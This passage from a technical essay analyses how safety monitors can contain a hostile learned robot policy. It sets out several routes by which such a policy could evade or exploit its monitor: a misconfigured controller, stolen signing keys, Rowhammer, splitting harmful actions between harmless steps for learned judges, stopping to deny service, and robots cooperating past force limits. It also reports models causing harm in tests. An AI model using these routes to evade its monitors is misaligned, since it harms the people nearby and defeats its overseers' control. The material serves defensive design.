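R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(program))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. Software can extend the register this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. A malicious program can therefore falsify later measurements, but it cannot erase its own measurement, which the previous program recorded before starting it.

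Remote attestation lets another computer, the verifier, check the record. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the robot's chip signs that number and the register's value with a protected key. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the register's value with the approved one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of such evidence depends on the implementation, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the chip's manufacturer. On a robot, a separate safety processor could run this check and withhold motor power until the robot passes.

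A robot that passes an attestation check in the morning may be running altered code by the afternoon. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the permitted age of the evidence as a policy choice, and distinguishes evidence of what code a machine loaded from evidence of how that code ran. Frequent checks help find a compromised robot, but they are too slow to prevent a collision. If checks run every ten seconds, an arm moving at 1.5 m/s could cross a metre of workspace more than ten times between checks.

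### One wrong line in the configuration

Suppose a robot has two identical network controllers. Controller A connects the policy to the warehouse network, and controller B connects the monitor to the motor drives. An engineer mistypes one digit of an address in the configuration file, which gives the policy's partition access to controller B as well. The monitor still has access, so the robot works normally.

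| Evidence | Result | Why it misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel's integrity proof | Still true | The file authorises the policy to use controller B |
| Verified system initialisation | Still true | It sets up exactly what the file lists |
| Monitor's safety proof | Still true | It covers only commands that pass through the monitor |
| Secure boot and attestation | Pass | The approved file contains the error |
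| Ordinary tests | Pass | A sound policy never uses controller B |

A hostile policy can now command 1.5 m/s directly while the monitor's stored limit remains at 0.25 m/s. If the earlier example arm (effective mass 15 kg) hits a person's chest at 1.5 m/s, the peak force is about 780 N, compared with the 280 N the standard allows. At 0.25 m/s, the peak force would be 130 N.

The error is worse if controller B can write directly to memory, because it may have permission to write to the monitor's message buffers, and a hostile policy could then use the controller to change them. The seL4 Foundation says the kernel's proofs carry over only if developers verify the drivers for such devices, and nobody can verify a driver that an attacker controls.

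A small program can check the configuration file against rules such as "only the monitor's partition may access the motor network". Someone other than the file's author should write the rules from the circuit diagram. Testers can also run a program in the policy's partition that tries to use every forbidden device, and confirm that each attempt fails. These checks can still miss an undocumented device or a change in the next version of the board.

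Attestation can protect the file from later tampering. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a system that measures Linux's access-control rules at boot and compares them with the expected version. This relies on the kernel continuing to enforce those rules after boot, an assumption that is easier to justify for a small verified kernel than for Linux. If the expected version contains a mistake, rules with the same mistake will pass the comparison.

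### Limits that software cannot raise

If someone changes the stored speed limit from 0.25 to 2.5 m/s, a perfect monitor will enforce 2.5 m/s. Every calibration routine or service tool that can write to the limits is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Cryptographic signatures on the stored values can detect unauthorised changes, but not a mistake by an authorised engineer.

A stronger defence is to store the limits in write-once memory, such as fuses on the chip. The designer can arrange the fuses so that any later change lowers the robot's speed limit. For example, the limit might start at 1.5 m/s and drop by 0.25 m/s each time one of five fuses is blown. The maker could then reduce the limit if new research on pain or injury justified it, but nobody could raise it again. An attacker with access to the fuses could still blow them and slow the robot permanently.

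A physical key switch wired to the motor drives is easier to reverse. It can select a low or high speed limit, and software cannot move its contacts. But people may leave it on the high setting, and a policy that controls an arm might be able to turn the key, so the switch should be out of the robot's reach.

Like the limits inside the drives, both methods suit only fixed maximum values.

### Updates and signing keys

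A robot's maker needs a way to replace the monitor's code, if only to fix flaws. Robots normally accept an update if its digital signature matches a key they trust. Anyone who steals the maker's signing key and can distribute updates can therefore replace the monitor on every robot, and secure boot will accept the replacement. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists firmware and safety monitors among a robot's supply-chain dependencies and warns that a compromised update can affect a whole fleet.

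Keys stored on the robot are another attack surface. Gong and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a tampered installation package for SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2, leaked the robot's credentials. An attacker could use them to send forged control messages that passed authentication.

The maker can require signatures from two people and keep the signing keys in hardware that never releases them. The policy and the monitor should have separate keys. A maker that retrains its policy every week needs people and servers that sign updates routinely, and an attacker who compromises them should not be able to sign a new monitor.

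Robots also have to refuse old kernel versions, because a version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Each robot should store the lowest acceptable version number in a counter that can only go up. The maker could still sign bad code. Sending each update to a few robots first can reveal obvious faults, but not a back door that stays dormant until the whole fleet has the update.

### Ports, remote links and management processors

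Manufacturers use debug ports to test boards and load firmware. Feng and colleagues warn that an unlocked port can let a person with physical access halt the processor, change its memory, bypass secure boot or alter the motor thresholds. The kernel cannot prevent this because the debug hardware operates beneath it. The manufacturer can disable the port permanently, which makes faulty robots harder to diagnose, or require a key to reopen it, which adds another key to protect. On some chips, software on one core can also debug another core, so the configuration must keep the policy from accessing those debug controls.

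Remote operation is less dangerous if the operator's commands go through the monitor, because an attacker who hijacks the link can send only the kinds of command that a compromised policy could already send. The danger comes from remote functions that bypass the monitor's checks, such as changing a limit or releasing the robot after a latched stop. Gong and colleagues list Bluetooth setup, telemetry, cloud connections and wireless updates among the services that can give attackers access to deployed robots.

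A safer design lets a remote link stop the robot but requires someone on site to release it. An attacker could still stop the robot repeatedly, which may cause a walking robot to fall.

Many large chips also contain a management processor, which starts the main cores and controls their power and clocks. It runs its own firmware, and on some chips it can access all memory. If that firmware misbehaves, it violates the assumption about direct memory access that seL4's proofs depend on.

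The policy's copy of Linux may need services from the management processor, such as a change of clock speed. A flaw in that processor's firmware could then let a hostile policy reach the monitor's memory. The hypervisor can restrict Linux to a short list of requests, but the manufacturer often keeps the firmware secret, so the robot's designer cannot check how it handles those requests. A monitor on a separate chip avoids this risk if the main chip's management processor cannot access the monitor's memory.

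### Faults in memory and processors

Correct software can give wrong results on faulty hardware. The seL4 Foundation points out that its proofs do not apply if, for example, a cosmic ray changes the contents of memory. Suppose the monitor stores a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second as an integer. If the bit worth 2,048 flips from zero to one, the limit becomes 2,298, more than nine times as high.

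Attackers can also cause faults deliberately. Feng and colleagues describe attacks with laser pulses, voltage changes and electromagnetic interference, some of which can defeat checks on a program's authenticity. These attacks generally require someone near the hardware. A compromised policy may be able to cause other faults through software alone by using Rowhammer, an effect in which certain patterns of memory access can disturb neighbouring memory cells.

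Researchers have used Rowhammer against graphics processors. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that faults in an NVIDIA card's memory let an attacker gain greater privileges on the main processor, even with an IOMMU in use. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that, with both an IOMMU and error-correcting memory switched on, one error that the correction missed was enough to gain full administrator control of the host computer.

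These results do not show that the same attack would defeat a separation kernel. *GPUBreach* calls for re-evaluating the trust that graphics drivers place in the hardware, but in a well-designed robot the graphics driver runs in the policy's partition. An attacker who takes over Linux there gains only what the worst-case threat model already assumes. A chip on which the policy and the monitor share main memory is a greater concern, because page tables and IOMMUs control which addresses software can use but do not prevent electrical disturbance between memory cells.

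The monitor can keep its limits in separate on-chip memory and store each value twice, stopping the robot if the copies disagree. Some safety processors run the same program on two cores and compare the results, which catches a fault in one core but not a design flaw that both share. Feng and colleagues write that malicious circuits may stay dormant during ordinary tests, and that secure boot hardware cannot show that a chip is free of them.

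Hardware must also stay within its rated temperature and voltage. A hostile policy can strain both limits by running every core, the graphics processor and all the motors at once. The monitor therefore needs its own regulated power supply and a circuit that triggers the fallback if the voltage drops.

### Where published attacks and defences cluster

Most security research on robots with large learned models concerns the model's inputs and outputs. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. It identifies the first part of the system that each attack compromises and also counts the other parts affected, so one record can appear in several rows of the table, which shows 6 of the paper's 12 categories.

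| Part of the system | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| Middleware, networks and external services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |

None of the survey's 12 categories is for boot code, firmware or processors, partly because Liu and colleagues include conventional robot security only where it directly affects systems with these models. They also warn that the number of papers measures academic attention, not the likelihood of an attack.

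Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They screened 290 papers, kept 96 and assigned each to the layer where its risk or defence begins. Their tables list 23 security defences: 7 for the model, 11 for the robot's own software and 5 for the systems around it. One of the 23 hardens middleware, and none protects boot code, firmware or the kernel.

The shortage matters because a filter on the policy's actions works only if the software and hardware beneath it are intact. Gong and colleagues note that robot defences often assume a trusted monitor. Protections such as secure boot are well established on other computers, so a robot maker does not have to invent them. But evidence from other devices may not carry over to robots. For example, Feng and colleagues cite a method, used on medical devices, that detects malware from changes in power consumption. A robot's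 power consumption also changes whenever it lifts something, which could make malware harder to detect.

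## Harm a policy can do within the limits

Suppose all six conditions hold: the limits, the monitor's logic and its sensing are correct, and a hostile policy cannot alter, delay or bypass the monitor. A hospital robot under that policy will never hit a nurse harder than the limits allow, but it can still hand her the wrong medicine while moving at a permitted 0.25 m/s.

### Why motion limits cannot separate harm from work

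The monitor cannot distinguish situations in which its sensors give the same readings, as with Wan and colleagues' hand behind the box. For example, two vials may have the same size and weight, but one contains the patient's drug and the other contains somebody else's. The joint angles, torques and distances are identical, so the monitor must allow both deliveries or block both. A better view of the space around the arm would not help, because only the printed labels distinguish the vials.

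Tighter limits don't help either. A speed limit affects how soon a valve is open, but not whether it opens.

*CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of household actions, links each hazard to properties of the objects involved, so the same action can be dangerous with one object and ordinary with another. *SayDo* (2026) tests robot-control models on eleven tasks whose instructions are harmless. The only sign of danger is in a laboratory's records, on a label, in the layout of the scene or in something the robot did earlier. Of these, a typical monitor could measure at most the layout.

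*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang et al., 2024) measured this gap on a real robot arm that people steered remotely, checking its motion against common-sense rules such as not moving a cup of water above a laptop. With a filter that enforced only geometric limits, the arm still broke the rules 31 to 65% of the time in five combinations of scene and held object.

Current models often cause this kind of harm without any attacker. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. The models caused actual or potential harm in 9 to 77% of runs. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, which an arm can do without colliding with anything.

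### What a hostile policy can still do

| Harm | A motion the monitor permits | What makes it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Handing over a vial | The vial is for another patient |
| Delayed accident | Pushing a trolley slowly and letting go | The floor slopes |
| Joint action | Pressing on something within the force limit | Another robot is pressing on it too |
| Disclosure | Driving past an open office | The camera is recording |
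| Damaged goods | Setting a box down beside a radiator | The contents must stay cold |
| Lost service | Standing still | Somebody is waiting for the delivery |

The monitor does not prevent delayed accidents, because its limits apply only while the robot is moving. Suppose a robot pushes a loaded trolley to the top of a ramp at 0.25 m/s and lets go. If the ramp drops by half a metre, the trolley reaches about 3 m/s at the bottom, ignoring friction. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) emphasises such cases, in which a robot completes its task but leaves a person, appliance or object in a dangerous state. To rule them out, the recoverable set would have to account for the trolley and everything else the robot can move.

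Several robots can also jointly exceed a force limit that each one obeys. If two arms each press on the same clamped hand with the permitted 140 newtons, the total force on it is 280 newtons. The designer could divide the limit by the number of machines within reach, but with four machines, each could then press with only 35 newtons. A shared monitor could allow each machine more force, but the network connecting it to the machines would become part of the trusted computing base.

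Robots can cause this problem without touching anyone. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) gives the example of warehouse robots that each behave correctly but together create a deadlock. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists, among the risks of multi-agent systems, agents deliberately cooperating to get round individual limits. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that software agents that are safe alone can be unsafe as a group. The theorem is about which programs an agent runs rather than how a robot moves, but the two arms pose the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues' survey of attacks and defences describes trust between robots as comparatively underexplored.

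Limits on motion do little to stop a policy from disclosing what its cameras record, and the policy needs those cameras to work. The separation kernel can keep the policy's partition off the network, but this rules out policies that run outside the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a robot's tasks, and developers can stream video and audio to it through an online interface. A robot that uses such a model sends out images during normal work.

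### Denial of service by stopping

A hostile policy can make the machine useless by sending no commands, or only commands that the monitor must reject. The monitor can prevent motion but cannot make the policy do useful work.

Franco and Gershenson cite computer scientist Fred Schneider's result that a monitor watching a program run can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. "The medicine eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because at any moment the medicine might still arrive later. "The medicine arrives by 14:30" is one, because a monitor can see when the deadline is missed. The monitor can then raise an alarm, but rejecting commands will not get the medicine there.

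Latching the machine in a stopped state after repeated rejections makes it easier for a compromised policy to keep it out of service. If someone needs five minutes to reach the robot and reset it, twelve latched stops an hour are enough to keep it stopped continuously. Some stops also cause harm directly, such as when a walking robot falls.

Outsiders can also exploit a sound policy's caution. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, found that false but plausible warnings could halt a simulated home robot. They tested four models with seven sets of defensive instructions. Every defence that reduced false stops also made the models respond less to real hazards. Some defences replaced the stops with false alerts or repeated acknowledgements, which also held up the work.

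Steinberg and Gal conclude that the fix is architectural, because the vulnerable systems feed unauthenticated speech straight into the model that chooses actions. An independent monitor makes it safer to remove that input, because the laser scanner triggers the stop when a person comes too close, whatever speech the policy has received. The policy would still miss spoken warnings about hazards that the monitor cannot measure, such as a gas leak, so people also need a physical stop button.

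### Safe and authorised are separate tests

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, propose checking each action in two independent ways. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, a the proposed action and t the time. The action is safe if

S(s, a) = 1

where S is the safety rule, which returns 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for all others. The action is authorised if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

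where Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that the mission M permits in that state at that time. The robot carries out the action only if it passes both tests.

In one example, a hospital robot has a signed mission to take a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Driving carefully to Station 103 would be safe but unauthorised, and the authorised trip to Station 101 would become unsafe if the robot sped past a patient. In tests with two language models as planners, the authorisation check rejected all 109 actions that fell outside the signed mission.

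An action can pass both the safety and authorisation tests and still do harm. If the pharmacist puts the wrong drug in the package, the robot's delivery will still pass both. Good results on a general safety benchmark don't replace the authorisation test, because such benchmarks do not address what a specific robot is allowed to do at a specific site (*ARC*, 2026).

### Signed permissions and geofences

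A signed task permission lets an operator decide in advance what the policy may do. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, the permission names the robot and lists the allowed actions, objects, regions and numerical limits. It also includes an expiry time and a one-time number that prevents reuse. The operator confirms the list and signs it with a cryptographic key, and a small program called a gate then compares every proposed action with the signed list. Any change needs a new signature, so the policy cannot extend its own permissions, whatever input it receives or output it generates.

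The gate's checks are mostly simple comparisons, which suit formal verification. The prototype has about 1,800 lines of Python. At the rate of the first seL4 proof, verifying that much code would take one person a little over two years. A production version would also need to be written in a simpler language, because otherwise the Python interpreter would be part of the trusted computing base.

Checking that the robot's physical action matches the permission is harder. The prototype checks named actions from a language model, such as delivering a certain package to a certain room. A vision-language-action model outputs motions instead, and an attacker who controls its partition can attach any name to them. The policy could label a motion as delivering the permitted package while the gripper holds a different one. The gate therefore needs its own barcode reader, position estimate and clock.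 Chepuri and Srivastava warn that if the position estimate confuses two rooms, a gate that works correctly may still approve an action in the wrong one.

The permission itself can also be wrong. In an early test, the signed mission left out the intended condition that the robot return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted a return that it should have blocked.

A geofence limits position, so it fits easily into the existing monitor. A fixed arm's joint encoders already provide its position. A mobile robot can compare its laser scans with a stored map, which takes more code but no neural network. The geofence can keep the robot out of an operating theatre, but it cannot detect whether the robot has a good reason to be in the corridor outside.

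### Limits that depend on the object

Brunke and colleagues add common-sense rules to a control barrier filter. Their system builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 depth-camera images and labels the objects in it. A language model then lists which positions relative to each object are unsafe, given what the robot is holding. If the robot holds a cup of water, the forbidden region around a laptop extends upwards beyond the arm's reach. The filter keeps the gripper out of that region just as it keeps the gripper from hitting a wall.

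With this filter on, the arm broke none of the generated rules in 40 remotely steered runs. On a test set of more than 50 correct rules, the language model that generates the rules found 99%, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. The other 40% restrict the arm unnecessarily. The experiments also assumed that nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it.

The barrier filter can remain small, but it now depends on a language model and on neural networks that find and label objects. Engineers could remove the language model by writing the rules by hand, but the monitor would still have to recognise the laptop and determine that the cup contains water.

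### RoboGuard and formal rules about meaning

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, divide the work between a language model and a formal check. Their system, RoboGuard, has three steps:

1. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone or avoiding hazardous areas.
2. A language model applies the rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and translates them into temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. This model never receives the user's instructions, so an attacker cannot influence it through them.
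3. A program checks the robot's plan against the resulting formulas. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

For instance, if the map shows a person in region 2, the second step might produce the formula

G ¬goto(region_2)

which means that the robot must never go to region 2. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the third step always produces a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the original plan was.

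In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%. The share was 5.2% when the attacker could adapt to RoboGuard and see its internal state. The failures came from the translation step, for example when the language model did not classify a hammer as a potential weapon. A hostile policy can search for similar omissions.

In these tests, the attacker manipulated the planner's instructions but did not control the computer the planner ran on. On the real robot, the planner and RoboGuard used the same map. An attacker in the policy's partition might remove a person from that map, so a robot built to withstand this threat would need separate mapping software in a protected partition.

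Engineers could also write the formulas by hand for a building with a fixed layout. The remaining checker would be small enough to verify, but it would cover only hazards the engineers had anticipated.

### Learned judges

Zhu and colleagues' proposed system, LEASH, uses learned judges to assess the meaning of an action. One judge reviews the task, another reviews each action, and a third reviews each operation that may be irreversible, such as pouring or opening the gripper. Each judge uses current camera images to give a safety score between 0 and 1, and LEASH blocks anything that does not exceed a set threshold. Each approval covers only the task, action or operation under review.

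A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed at least ten checks, so Zhu and colleagues switched to faster models built for such decisions. LEASH reduced harm with all six planning models, and with four of them the harm rate on the physical robot fell to zero. But there were only 13 physical tasks, and a system that fails on one task in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time if the tasks were independent.

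A hostile planner could also exploit LEASH. The judges receive only the last five actions, so the planner could separate the parts of a harmful sequence with harmless steps. Only the planner can end a task that has begun, and it can make a new proposal after every rejection.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that leading models recognised the type of injury risk in written scenarios more than 90% of the time. Even the best models were right about how an action would affect safety only 74% of the time. When the models had to pick objects from images to suit a robot's physical limits, their choices broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which is a problem if the model judging safety has to run on the robot.

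Those results are from September 2025, and newer models are better. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. The model's average error when locating a key event in a video is 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s covers 24 centimetres in that time, so a model like this cannot replace the distance monitor. Liu and colleagues list the conflict between real-time limits and thorough semantic checks as an open problem.

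| Addition | New trusted sensing | New trusted code | Small and verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed permissions | Object identity, location and time | Signature check, gate and mission compiler | Mostly |
| Geofence | Location | Localisation and a comparison | Yes, with simple localisation |
| Object-specific limits | Depth and colour cameras | Mapping, object recognition and often a language model | Only the filter |
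| RoboGuard | Map of rooms, objects and people | Language model and plan checker | Only the plan checker |
| Learned judges | Camera images | One or more large neural networks | No |

### How much the envelope should cover

The argument for a minimal envelope is that its guarantee covers every possible command, whereas a hostile policy can search for a learned judge's mistakes. Engineers have to update and recheck a large judge far more often than a speed limit, and stricter judges reject more good actions. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) notes that stronger safety behaviour can lead robots to reject safe tasks.

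The opposing argument is that a minimal envelope misses the harms that matter most. A hospital robot that moves slowly may cause only a bruise if it bumps into somebody, but it can still kill a patient by delivering the wrong drug. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish motion safety from decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in context, and human-centred safety, which concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. They argue that no single layer can provide all three. A motion filter cannot detect that handing somebody a knife is dangerous, and a model that can detect the danger may be too slow to prevent a collision.

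Both sides can have most of what they want if the additional checks can only forbid actions. The robot then moves only when the motion monitor and every other check allow it. A mistaken judge might allow the wrong medicine, but it cannot override the motion monitor's speed limit. Kim and colleagues' design is similar, with one gate for plans and another for motions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also describes several layers of safeguards, none of them perfect.

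The judges should run outside the monitor's partition, so that an attacker who takes over a judge cannot change the motion limits. A judge's rejection should trigger the usual fallback controller instead of an abrupt stop. Signed permissions and geofences are the best additions to start with, because a hostile policy gains nothing by repeating a forbidden request to them, as long as their sensors are reliable.

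### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose the hospital robot is a wheeled base that carries medicine in a locked drawer, and its policy is hostile. The monitor controls the drawer lock and access to the wheel motors. It has its own laser scanner, barcode reader and staff badge reader. An operator has signed the mission to Nurse Station 101. The table assumes this equipment works and that the motion limits suit patients, whom the industrial standards do not cover.

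| Harm | Motion limits alone | With the lock, readers and signed mission |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a patient too hard | Prevented | Prevented |
| Giving the package to the wrong person | Untouched | Prevented |
| Delivering late | Untouched | Reduced |
| Blocking a fire door | Untouched | Reduced |
| Filming patients | Untouched | Reduced if the policy has no network access |
| Delivering a drug that the pharmacist mislabelled | Untouched | Untouched |
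| Frightening a patient | Reduced | Reduced |

The lock prevents a wrong delivery through checks that require no medical knowledge. At the pharmacy, the monitor locks the drawer only if the barcode matches the signed mission. It opens the drawer only at Station 101, before 14:30 and after an authorised nurse presents a badge. The policy can drive to Station 103, but nobody there can take the package. This works because the policy controls the wheels but not the drawer. If it also had an arm that could reach the medicine, the monitor would need to track every package the arm touched.

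The policy can still delay every delivery, but the monitor could alert staff in time for them to act. If the trip normally takes four minutes, the monitor could send the alert when the robot has not arrived by 14:20. Staff would then have ten minutes to find the robot and open the drawer with a physical key.

Fire doors are harder to protect. A geofence can forbid parking in front of one, but the monitor responds to most problems by stopping the robot, so the policy can block the door by causing a problem there. The monitor could let the robot pass the door only when the space beyond is clear. The robot could still break down on the way past, so staff also need to be able to release the wheels and push it aside.

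The policy can also make the robot follow a frightened patient along the corridor at the minimum permitted distance. The robot stays within its speed limit and the signed region, and it may still reach Station 101 on time.
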